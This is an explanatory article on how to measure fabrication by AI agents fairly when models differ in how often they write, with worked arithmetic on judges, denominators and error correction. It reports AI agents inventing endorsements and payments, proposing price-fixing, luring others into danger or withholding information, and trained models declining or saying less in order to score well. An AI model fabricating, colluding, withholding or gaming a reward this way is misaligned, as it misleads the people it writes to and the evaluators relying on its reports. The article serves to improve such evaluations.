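# Telling fabrication from silence when comparing language models that send different numbers of messages

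## Why few fabrications can mean honesty or silence

Language models increasingly work as agents that pursue a goal over many steps, operate a computer, and write to people along the way. Sometimes they fabricate, which means they present something as fact that their evidence does not support, such as an endorsement nobody gave or a payment nobody made. People who compare how much models fabricate often begin by counting fabrications, but a model can have a low count either because it seldom makes things up or because it seldom writes to anyone.

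### The AI Village emails

A case from late 2025 shows the difficulty. Since April 2025, the charity AI Digest has run the AI Village, a long experiment in which agents built on different companies' models pursue open-ended goals that the staff assign. Each agent has a computer, an email account and access to a shared group chat. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky's November 2025 post on the AI Village blog, describes what happened when two of those goals led the agents to write to strangers. The first goal was to reduce global poverty, for which they promoted a tool that checks eligibility for benefits. The second was to create a popular daily puzzle game, which they pitched to games journalists and podcast hosts.

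In two weeks, four agents running on Anthropic's Claude models attempted about 300 emails, most of which contained falsehoods. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. One charity, Heifer International, had replied to the poverty campaign and declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nonetheless told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool. Over tens of emails the claim grew until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although Opus 4.1's own memory file recorded the rejection.

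The other companies' agents sent far fewer emails. OpenAI's GPT-5 sent 7, which contained similar fabrications. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 7 truthful ones, and OpenAI's o3 sent none.

Tekofsky called Gemini the most honest agent so far "if we had to call it", but conceded that it "didn't send many [emails] to begin with". The small number matters because most of the Claude agents in the puzzle-game batch started out accurate and began to invent things only after 5 to 10 emails. (Sonnet 4.5 invented things from the start, telling one recipient that it had followed his channel "for years".) An agent that stops at seven emails may have stopped just before it would have started inventing things. Tekofsky reasons this way about GPT-5, which might plausibly have moved on to wilder claims if it had sent dozens. There are no outreach emails from o3 to judge, so the guess that it would have been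 untruthful rests on its conduct elsewhere, such as making up the result of a vote in its own favour.

The comparison with GPT-5 does favour Gemini. Each sent seven emails, but only GPT-5 made things up in them, so volume cannot explain the difference. The cause might be the model, the agent's accumulated memory, or chance, and seven emails without fabrications are limited evidence. Gemini was not reliable on every subject either, since it blamed software bugs for its own misplaced clicks. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky's follow-up of February 2026, calls the Village's events "existence proofs" and warns against reading them as controlled measurements, because each model had only one running copy with one history. The award is therefore a guess, though not an unreasonable one.

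A fairer test would compare the same number of emails from each agent. Nobody appears to have published a study that compares fabrication across models using equal numbers of messages, in the Village or elsewhere.

### Messages, opportunities and exposure

An agent is a language model run in a loop. Binksmith describes the loop in *How the AI Village works*. Software sends the model a prompt containing its situation, its memory and recent events. The model replies by picking one tool from a menu, such as typing text, clicking at given coordinates or sending a message to the group chat. The software carries out the choice, takes a screenshot and prompts the model again. This software, which supplies the prompts, tools and message channels, is the agent's harness.

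Each pass through the loop counts as one opportunity to send a message, whether or not the model sends one. The speaking rate is the number of messages sent divided by the number of opportunities. Silence covers passes on which the model sent nothing and cases in which it declined to answer a question. Researchers can count all of these if the records are good enough. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, for instance, includes a timeline of about 233,000 events that marks when agents talked, waited or paused.

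Silence can be harmless, or it can be withholding, which means leaving out information the model has and the recipient needs. The research group EleutherAI points out that deception in long agent tasks may take the form of omission, with no single false claim to find, which makes it harder to label and detect.

A message is one email or chat post. A claim is one checkable statement, and a message may contain none, one or many. Counting messages instead of claims can change the fabrication rate substantially. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) split 31,608 agent outputs into 85,022 claims, about 2.7 per output, and classed 5,540 as hallucinated. That is 6.5% of claims, but if each hallucinated claim were in a different output, 17.5% of outputs would contain one.

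A fabrication need not be a lie. Tekofsky avoided that word for the emails because nobody could establish what the agents intended, and their written reasoning contained no declared plan to deceive. A review of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, reported in the February follow-up, did find 64 cases where an agent stated an intent to fabricate something and then did so. Where there is no sign of such intent, the narrower word is confabulation. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI hallucinations, describes this kind of error, in which a system with no intent to deceive confidently produces falsehoods. The distinction usually doesn't need to be settled before counting, since a charity that reads about an invented endorsement is misinformed either way.

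Exposure is the amount of communication in which a fabrication could have occurred, counted in messages, claims or opportunities. The idea applies to any bad event, such as a crime in a simulated society. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported on simulations by the company Emergence AI, each with ten agents and a planned length of 15 days. Agents on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes, nearly four times the 183 committed by agents on Grok 4.1 Fast. But the Grok society died out within four days, while Gemini's lasted the full 15, so both had about 46 crimes per day.

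The GPT-5-mini society recorded only two crimes, but it lasted just seven days because its agents neglected their own survival. It is hard to know how much credit they deserve for the low count. Claude Sonnet 4.6's society recorded no crimes, and that zero means more because the whole population survived and the agents were clearly active, casting 332 votes on 58 proposals.

### How the two rates combine

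For messages, the relation between honesty and silence is a single line of arithmetic:

fabrications per opportunity = speaking rate × fabrications per message

Suppose *F* is the number of messages that contain at least one fabrication, *M* is the number of messages sent, and *O* is the number of opportunities. Then *F*/*O* = (*M*/*O*) × (*F*/*M*), because *M* cancels. The equation holds for any log that contains at least one message, however the model behaves.

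Suppose two models each have 1,000 opportunities. Model A sends 50 messages and fabricates in 40 of them, while model B sends 400 and also fabricates in 40:

A: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04  B: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04

Models A and B tie on the left side of the equation, but a message from A probably contains a fabrication, while most messages from B don't. The choice of denominator can therefore determine which model ranks as more honest.

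The emails seem to fit this pattern, though the numbers are rough. If more than half of the Claude agents' 300 emails were false, the agents averaged over 37 false emails each, at least five times GPT-5's total of at most seven. Tekofsky nonetheless found basically the same pattern of invention in GPT-5's emails, so much of the gap probably comes from how often each agent wrote. o3 sent no emails, so its rate of fabrications per opportunity is zero, which looks perfect, but its rate per message is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

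The equation is harder to use for prediction because the rates on its right side can influence each other. If agents tend to start fabricating after 5 to 10 emails, an agent that writes more will also fabricate in a larger share of its emails, so Gemini's lack of fabrications in seven emails doesn't show that it would have none in seventy.

A model's speaking rate also depends on the setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent few outreach emails, but in the first 24 weeks it sent more group-chat messages than any other agent, according to Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers*. Tekofsky attributes differences in chattiness mostly to the speed of each company's service and to the harness, and only slightly to the models' decisions. The harness has also changed since the email campaigns. Binksmith explains that agents must now get the staff's approval before they contact people who have not written to them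 first, so a count of outreach emails today would partly measure what the staff allow.

### Who needs the distinction

Someone who chooses a model because it fabricated little in a test may get one that simply wrote few messages. Fabrications per opportunity are a fair forecast of the harm if the job leaves the model as free to stay quiet as the test did, but most jobs don't. A model that wrote seven emails in a test and must write a hundred a day at work can no longer avoid fabricating by staying quiet, so the harm depends on how often its messages are false.

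The opposite mistake is to reject a model because it acts often. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for managing computer systems and recorded whether they acted. An agent built on DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83.0% of runs, while those built on Anthropic's Haiku acted in about 48%. The DeepSeek agent had the highest rate of actions on the wrong target (31.8%) but also the highest rate of safe successes (36.8%), so a buyer who looked only at errors would reject the agent that most often did the job safely.

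Evaluators make a different error when they credit silence as honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to contradict what they had stated when asked neutrally, and scored each model as one minus its share of lies. Evasive answers do not count as lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4%. But no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude's must have been evasions or cases where it held no consistent belief. Reading the score as the share of honest answers would therefore be a mistake. Ren and colleagues report this middle group and state that their test covers false statements but not omissions.

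Tests of phone-use agents, which operate apps on a user's behalf, have the same problem, but with actions instead of words. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) distinguishes harmful actions, safe actions, and cases where the agent does nothing useful at the decisive moment. Agents with fewer of these cases also tended to be better at using phones in general, with a correlation of 0.906. This suggests that the inaction was mostly due to inability, so an evaluator who scored it as caution would be rewarding models for lacking ability.

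For developers the risk is that training produces silence and they mistake it for accuracy. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, give figures that fit the equation directly, if wrong answers stand in for fabrications and questions for opportunities. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Compared with the same model merely prompted to decline when unsure, wrong answers fell from 44.5% of questions to 5.1%. That looks like a triumph until one splits it up:

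before: 0.675 × 0.659 = 0.445  after: 0.170 × 0.300 = 0.051

The model went from attempting about two questions in three to attempting about one in six. Its wrong answers fell almost ninefold. Declining more questions accounted for a factor of four and making fewer errors per attempt for only a factor of 2.2, and even that smaller gain may partly reflect which questions it still answered. Correct answers also fell, from 23.0% to 11.9%. When Gao and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for correct answers and nothing for declining, it got 37.0% right and 63.0% wrong, so the cautious version declined many questions it could have answered correctly.

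Training can also reduce how much a model says in each answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes models that learn to write much shorter, less detailed responses when rewarded for factual precision, because one correct fact earns the same perfect score as fifty. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same evasion. A model trained this way still answers every question, so its speaking rate does not change, and a developer has to count the claims in its answers to see how much it has left out.

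## Deciding which messages count as fabricated

Both fabrication rates depend on *F*, the number of messages that contain a fabrication, and so on the rule for deciding which messages those are. The strictness of the rule matters mainly because it often affects some models more than others. Models differ in how long and how vague their messages are, and in how much they discuss what other agents wrote.

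### What to check, and against what

Labellers can check a claim against the state of the world or against what the speaker had observed. In the AI Village, an agent that repeated Sonnet 4.5's claim about Heifer International in good faith would have written something false, but based on a colleague's message. Opus 4.1 had no such excuse, because its memory file recorded the rejection. Only a check against what the speaker had observed separates these two cases. That check also catches lucky guesses, such as an agent that reports a payment without looking and happens to be right.

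The speaker's evidence is the better standard because fabrication is defined by it. It is also harder to apply, because the labeller needs a record of everything the agent saw. One resource-gathering simulation's designers had such a record. When an agent writes about its own past actions, it normally has some record of them, so a test built around such claims can use a log of events instead and label most messages the same way.

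Promises and plans need separate treatment. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a survival game said they would do next with what they then did, and counted 44% of declarations as lies even when the rules did not permit lying. But this method also counts an agent as lying when it changed its mind for a good reason. Most mismatches were announced attacks that never happened or hit a different target. Only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations were declarations of peace followed by an attack.

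Some claims can't be checked. Giving them their own label and reporting how many each model has is safer than counting them as true, which favors vague models, or as fabricated, which penalizes models that write about things the logs don't cover. If 10 of a model's 100 claims are false and another 30 can't be checked, between 10% and 40% of its claims are false, so another model with 15% false claims has not clearly done worse.

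*Human Values Matter* (2026) counts a statement as deception only if the agent intentionally contradicts its own perception of the world. That is a reasonable definition of lying, but applying it requires evidence about motives that labellers seldom have. Intent is therefore best recorded as a separate label alongside fabrication.

Scoring for deception can also count silence. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly and the others don't. The informed agent is scored as deceptive if it lures another agent into the room, stays silent, or goes along with a plan that sends someone there. By this standard, Grok 4.6 was deceptive in 100% of its runs, including 69% in which it stayed silent or went along with such a plan. Without those runs, its rate would fall to about 31%, while Claude Opus 5 would stay at 90% or more because it lured others in 90%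 of its runs. Withholding is worth measuring, but if it is included in a fabrication count, readers can't tell whether a model fabricated or withheld information.

### The Vending-Bench Arena study

The largest labelled set of agents' emails comes from *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026). It contains 2,583 emails that agents on 13 models sent each other in 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation maintained by Andon Labs. Each run usually has four agents, which operate competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, sets its own prices and buys stock from suppliers. The agents can also send each other money, goods and private emails. They are instructed to run the business profitably, and their instructions contain nothing for or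 against deception.

Li and colleagues labelled the emails in three stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the judge, the model that labels other models' messages. It read each email with the model names hidden and sorted it as misaligned, neutral, pro-competitive or unclear. At this stage the judge had only the text, so it could call a factual claim false only if the email contradicted itself or contained impossible arithmetic.

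In the second stage, the same model extracted specific claims about the sender's identity, retail prices, cash balance, stock and past actions. Ordinary code then compared each claim with the simulator's logs and returned true, false or insufficient data. One materially false claim was enough to relabel the whole email. The code made an exception for cash balances, which change during the day, because checking them against one logged value flagged too many honest statements.

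In the third stage, a judge read a summary of the agent's reasoning from just before it sent the email and looked for a plan to mislead, manipulate or collude. The judge did not see the email.

The pipeline classed 12.58% of the emails as misaligned, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 16.6%. That is not a fabrication rate, because the category also includes threats, manipulation and proposals to fix retail prices, and an email that proposes a price cartel can be entirely truthful. False factual claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails, or 8.17% of all emails, which is the closest figure to a fabrication rate in the study. The totals move a good deal with the rule for counting:

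| Rule for counting an email | Emails | Share of 2,583 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned in any way, according to the main judge | 325 | 12.58% |
| Contains a false factual claim | 211 | 8.17% |
| Misaligned, leaving out audited false claims with no confirmed intent | 194 | 7.51% |
| Misaligned according to all three judges Li and colleagues tried | 192 | 7.43% |
| Misaligned according to at least one of the three | 428 | 16.57% |

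Most of the false claims (84.5%) were about past actions, with 137 about payments and 70 about product transfers. The agents could have checked every payment claim with their banking tool, and in 73% of cases the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day, so these claims count as fabrications by either standard. It is less clear whether the false transfer claims do, because no tool gave the agents a history of past transfers. The checking code also had to infer transfers from stock levels, so it probably missed some false claims.

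Of the 131 emails that made false claims and had reasoning available, the audit's main judge confirmed intent in none, and two other judges confirmed it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. These are minimum figures because the summaries leave out much of the agents' reasoning. An evaluator who required proof of intent would have excluded nearly all the fabrications. The audit also found 69 emails that looked harmless although the reasoning behind them showed knowing misrepresentation.

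The models sent between 21 and 469 emails each, and their misalignment rates ran from 3.5% to 38.1%. Li and colleagues call these rates descriptive, and there are good reasons to be cautious about using them to rank the models by honesty. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but its misaligned emails were heavily weighted towards explicit price-fixing, so it was not necessarily the worst fabricator. And for a model with 21 emails, changing one label moves the rate by nearly five percentage points.

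Counting affected runs is no way around the problem. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations and in 59 of the 79 cases (74.7%) of one agent running one business. Every model sent at least one in half or more of its runs. But this measure favours quiet models, because each extra email is another chance to fail. If every email had an independent 12.58% chance of being misaligned, an agent that sent 5 would have a 49% chance of at least one, and an agent that sent 30 would have a 98% chance. (Fabrications cluster within runs, so the real gap is smaller.)

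The timing of messages matters too. Several agents in the AI Village got worse as they wrote more, but in Vending-Bench Arena the odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 simulated days, leaving them at roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year. The decline also appears when each agent is compared only with itself, so the bankruptcy of badly behaved agents cannot fully explain it. An agent that stopped writing early would probably have looked too good in the Village and too bad in the Arena.

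The odds that an agent's next email was misaligned were also 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails it had received from the same counterparty was misaligned. Part of that gap reflects differences between agents, but the odds were still 1.42 times as high when Li and colleagues compared each agent with itself. The association may not be causal. Still, a model that spends the year writing to a dishonest competitor may end up with a worse record than it would have had with honest correspondents, while a model that writes to nobody isn't tested at all.

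### How judge errors favour one model over another

Li and colleagues repeated all three stages with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, judges from two other companies. These agreed with the main judge on 93.3% and 94.0% of emails and ranked the 13 models in much the same order (rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.87). Overall agreement was high partly because about 87% of the emails were neutral and easy to agree on. Among flagged emails, agreement was only 73% to 75%.

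Most of the disagreements (71.8%) arose because one judge missed a claim that another extracted. Only 2 of the 472 disagreements arose because the code reached different verdicts on comparable claims. So the weak point was finding the claims. If every judge misses a fabricated claim, it is never checked against the logs, so it isn't counted and the email looks honest.

One of the researchers, who had also written the labelling rules, labelled 50 emails by hand to test the first stage. The judge agreed with 92% of these labels, with a sensitivity of 0.571 and a specificity of 0.977. These figures work out to 4 of 7 misaligned emails caught and 42 of 43 acceptable emails correctly passed. All three judges gave identical labels on this sample and missed the same three misaligned emails, so agreement between judges is poor evidence that they have caught every misaligned email.

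If sensitivity and specificity are known, one can correct a measured rate. Let *R* be the true share of messages with a fabrication, *r* the share the judge flags, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The flagged messages are the fabrications that the judge caught plus the honest messages that it wrongly accused:

*r* = *s* × *R* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *R*)

Solving for the true rate gives

*R* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

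*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with *s* and *c* estimated from human labels. It raises the Vending-Bench misalignment rate from 12.6% to 18.7%, with a confidence interval of 6.7% to 55.7%. The interval is wide because the sensitivity estimate is based on only seven emails. The corrected figure is also only a rough guide, because the hand labels tested the judge's reading of the text and not the later check against the logs.

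When people compare counts, false labels count against models that send more messages. At a specificity of 0.977, a model that sent 469 honest emails would get about 11 false labels on average, while one that sent 21 would get about half of one. Dividing by the number of messages removes this bias, but false labels can still outnumber correct ones when the true rate is low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives an example in which one item in 1,000 is a real violation. A labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items then reports almost twice the true rate.

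Missed fabrications can favour either kind of model, depending on which kind's fabrications the judge misses more often. Suppose two models both fabricate in 20% of their messages, but one writes short notes and the other writes long letters. If the judge catches 80% of the fabrications in the notes and 50% of those in the letters, the measured rates will be 16% and 10%, and the model that writes letters will look more honest.

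There is some evidence that judges are less accurate on very long outputs. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how well a judge separated hallucinated outputs from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge scored between 0.89 and 0.97 when outputs were split into four groups by length, but only 0.80 on the longest tenth, give or take about 0.11. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found no such drop when a judge checked individual facts. That judge was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% accurate on long ones. Checking each claim separately may therefore remove much of the problem, provided that somebody has found all the claims.

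The bias could also be in the opposite direction. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, enough that length alone detects hallucinations surprisingly well. A judge that had only learned to flag long messages could therefore do well in a validation test and then wrongly flag honest messages from a wordy model as fabricated.

Errors that differ between models can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the judges' marks showed it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. The sum *s* + *c* − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 on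 Qwen's.

Fiedler tried the obvious correction, estimating the judges' error rates once and applying the same adjustment to both models, but this increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Only a method that used separate human labels for each model got the direction right, though it overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 14 points. The test measured right and wrong answers rather than fabricated emails, but the arithmetic is not specific to biology.

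### When a judge counts reports of other agents' errors

Agents often quote and dispute each other's claims. An agent that writes "the booking record says Lisbon, but our task says Barcelona" has mentioned a wrong destination without asserting it. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found that a judge had counted such sentences as hallucinations, and therefore withdrew the main conclusion of an earlier version of the paper.

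In the experiment, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor plan a holiday together. The booking agent's instructions contain the wrong destination and tell it to report that destination in every update. In one condition the agents exchange no messages, and in another each agent's full output goes to both teammates. The original judge compared each output with six facts about the trip and flagged any statement incompatible with them. The share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with broadcasting, and Rodrigues concluded that the wrong destination was spreading through the team.

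For the re-scoring, Rodrigues fixed the analysis plan in advance and had three judges from three companies label 1,832 saved outputs again. For each fact, a judge decided whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to someone else, asserted the right value, or did not address the fact. The majority label counted. For the main comparison, with agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, the results were:

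| Share of facts per output | No messages (25 trials) | Full broadcast (10 trials) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Wrong value asserted or attributed | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong value only attributed to someone else | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The new judges roughly reproduced the old increase when Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value. When Rodrigues counted only assertions, there was instead a small decrease that could easily be chance. In the broadcast condition, the planner and the advisor produced 50 of the outputs. By majority label, 49 of these attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source, one gave the correct destination, and none asserted the wrong one.

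The original scoring therefore penalised agents for pointing out a teammate's error. An agent that ignored its teammates or kept quiet about the conflict would have scored better. In a comparison of models, the same mistake would favour the model that discusses other agents' claims least.

It is unclear how far this generalises. The prompts told the agents to flag discrepancies, although attributed errors still increased in later trials without those instructions. No human has yet checked the labels. In 40 new trials per condition, asserted errors fell by 0.051 under broadcasting if two Claude judges had to agree, but rose by 0.016 if either one was enough. Agents on Llama 3.3 asserted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 outputs. So broadcasting may spread some errors, but every increase in asserted errors that any of the judges found was far smaller than the original 0.265. The planned re-scoring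 cost $2.71, so expense is no reason to skip distinguishing asserted errors from attributed ones.

### Checking the labels

An evaluator should first remove the names of models and companies from the messages, including from signatures and email addresses. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. Removing names leaves the style intact, however, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, found that they favoured their own models' answers even without names. Revealing the names changed the size of the bias by only about 8%. Li and colleagues' main judge gave its worst rate to its own model, which is somewhat reassuring.

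The second precaution is to use judges from several model families, without expecting too much from a large panel. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. They were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and even their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for the same family.

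Strong judges may be especially alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its independent evidence, from 1.9 judges to 3.8. The mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), so the weaker judges are more useful for exposing shared blind spots than for outvoting the strong ones. Once a panel includes two or three model families, money is better spent on human labels than on more judges.

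Those human labels should cover every model in each band of message length, such as short, medium and long. Within each band, the evaluator should sample both messages the judge flagged and messages it passed, because any fabrications it missed will be among those it passed. If flagged messages are more likely to be sampled, the evaluator should weight each message by one divided by its chance of selection. Otherwise the estimates of sensitivity and specificity will be biased.

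Labellers need the logs as well as the messages. Li and colleagues audited nine emails that the log check had relabelled as false, and a reader could not have spotted the deciding falsehood from the text of any of them. Labellers should also label one message at a time, without seeing the judge's verdict. The evidence for labelling messages singly is old and concerns models, not people. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) found in *ReFACT* that GPT-4o was worse at spotting planted scientific errors when it saw two answers side by side.

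People's errors also depend on length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants correctly rejected wrong AI answers about 54% of the time when the answers were of medium length, but only 25% of the time when they were short and 31% when they were long. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if an evaluator treats human labels as the truth, the judge's measured sensitivity only describes how well it agrees with a fallible person. Having a second person label part of the sample gives some idea of how error-prone the labels are.

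The evaluator can use these labels to calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and correct each model's rate with its own figures. Fiedler got the most dependable results from a different correction, which starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all of a model's messages and its rate on the labelled ones. When the judge is poor, this method relies mostly on the human labels, whereas the formula above divides by a number close to zero. If the judge turns out to classify one model's messages much more accurately than another's, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of picking whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

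## Choosing what to divide the fabrications by

After labelling the messages, an evaluator has a count of fabrications for each model and needs to divide it by the number of claims, messages, opportunities or runs.

### Four rates

As before, suppose a model has *O* opportunities, sends *M* messages and fabricates in *F* of those messages. Suppose also that *B* of its *K* checkable claims are fabrications, and that *D* of its *N* runs contain at least one fabrication.

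| Rate | Formula | Question it answers | Kind of model it flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per claim | *B* / *K* | How likely is a single statement to be a fabrication? | One that surrounds its fabrications with easy true statements |
| Per message | *F* / *M* | How likely is the next message to contain a fabrication? | One that puts little in each message |
| Per opportunity | *F* / *O* | How often will the model send a fabrication if it stays as free to keep quiet as it was in the test? | One that seldom writes |
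| Share of runs | *D* / *N* | How likely is a whole session to contain at least one fabrication? | One that seldom writes, or whose runs end early |

The per-claim rate is the easiest for a model to lower without becoming more honest. Suppose an email makes two claims, and one of them, that a payment has gone out, is false. If the model adds eight true claims about its stock and prices, the email's per-claim rate falls from 50% to 10%, but the email still contains the false claim about the payment.

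The per-opportunity rate depends on what the evaluator counts as an opportunity. If two agents each send ten fabricated messages in a day, but one works in 1,000 small steps and the other in 200 large ones, their rates per step are 1% and 5%, even though their rates per day are equal. When models work at different speeds, an hour or a completed task may be a fairer unit than a step.

The share of runs with at least one fabrication quickly nears 100% as runs get longer, so two models can have almost the same share even when one fabricates several times as often as the other. This measure suits jobs that a single fabrication would ruin, provided that every model's runs are equally long.

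### Why messages with more claims look worse

Suppose every claim a model makes has the same chance *p* of being a fabrication, independently of the others. A message with *k* claims is free of fabrication only if all *k* claims are, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Therefore

share of messages with a fabrication = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose two models each have a 3% chance of fabricating any given claim, but one puts two claims in each message and the other puts ten. A fabrication would appear in 5.9% of the first model's messages (1 − 0.97²) and 26.3% of the second's (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Measured per message, the second model looks more than four times as bad, although its individual claims are just as reliable. To pass on 100 facts, the first would need 50 messages and the second 10, and each would get about three facts wrong.

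Real fabrications are seldom independent. If a model fabricates 3% of its claims, the share of its ten-claim messages containing a fabrication can be as low as 3%, when the fabrications fill whole messages, or as high as 30%, when no message has more than one. When every message has *k* claims and a fraction *p* of all claims are fabricated, the per-message rate lies between *p* and *k* × *p*. This range is wide enough that comparing the per-message rates of a terse model and a wordy one is of little use without the number of claims per message.

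OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5, gives both kinds of rate for four models. It covers factual errors in answers to users rather than fabrications by agents, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
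| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o per claim but slightly less accurate per response. It made about 8.8 claims per response, compared with GPT-4o's 7.8. Both differences in accuracy are small and could be chance, so it is reasonable to treat the two models as about equally reliable. gpt-5-thinking's lead is clearer, since it had the lowest error rate by either measure while making nearly as many claims as GPT-4o.

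These figures also show that the independence formula can be far off. It predicts that about 70% of o3's responses would contain a wrong claim, but 22.0% contained a major one. Some of the difference arises because the response column leaves out minor errors, and some probably arises because errors cluster in difficult answers.

### The resource-gathering simulation

The choice between dividing by messages and dividing by opportunities can matter even more. In a simulation described in *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), this choice more than doubles the gap between two groups of agents. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) reports the same main results more briefly.

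Four agents scout for a shared settlement, which starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water and consumes one of each per round. If either runs out, everyone loses. A game lasts ten rounds, so the settlement will run out of water unless somebody brings more. The four regions form a ring, and an agent sees only the region it is in. A random event occurs in one region each round. Early events mostly bring new resources, while later ones are more often threats or losses.

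Each round has two phases. In the first, every agent writes a plan that the others never see, and may send one public and one private message. Most messages are reports about a region or promises to another agent. In the second phase, the agents read their messages and then move, gather a resource, deposit resources in the settlement or stay put.

All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, and Shi varied only their goals. In the aligned condition, all four agents' goal was to ensure the settlement's survival. In the competitive condition, each agent's goal was to end with the most resources. The mixed condition had two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one whose goal was to visit every region. Shi ran 50 trials of each condition. The opportunity here is an agent-round, which is one agent's turn in one round. With four agents and ten rounds per trial, there were 2,000 agent-rounds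 per condition and 6,000 overall.

Ordinary code compared each report with a log of what its sender had observed. The code counted a message as deceptive if it contained a fabrication, denied that anything had happened when something had, or used vague words to play down a large quantity. In one example, from a run with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, an agent in a region with one unit of food and no water reported finding three units of water. Nothing had yet put the agent under pressure, and Shi classed the fabrication as unplanned.

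The code also counts a report as a fabrication if the sender has never visited the region, even when a teammate has and the report is correct. Because a teammate's message is evidence, a stricter definition of fabrication would exclude many of these reports. The figures below may therefore overstate fabrication, perhaps most for the aligned agents, who shared the most information and so had the most to pass on.

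| Condition | Messages per agent-round | Deceptive share of checkable messages | Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned | 0.86 | 28.65% | 23.25 |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 19.31% | 14.20 |
| All competitive | 0.41 | 21.65% | 7.95 |

The aligned agents were 1.3 times as deceptive as the competitive ones per message and 2.9 times as deceptive per opportunity. Cohen's *d*, which expresses a gap in units of the typical spread between trials, rises from 0.65 to 2.22. The gap is wider per opportunity because the competitive agents wrote less than half as often. They hoarded instead, spending 71% of their actions on gathering and 9% on deposits, compared with 56% and 17% for the aligned agents.

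The competitive agents have a slightly higher fabrication rate than the mixed group per message but a much lower one per opportunity.

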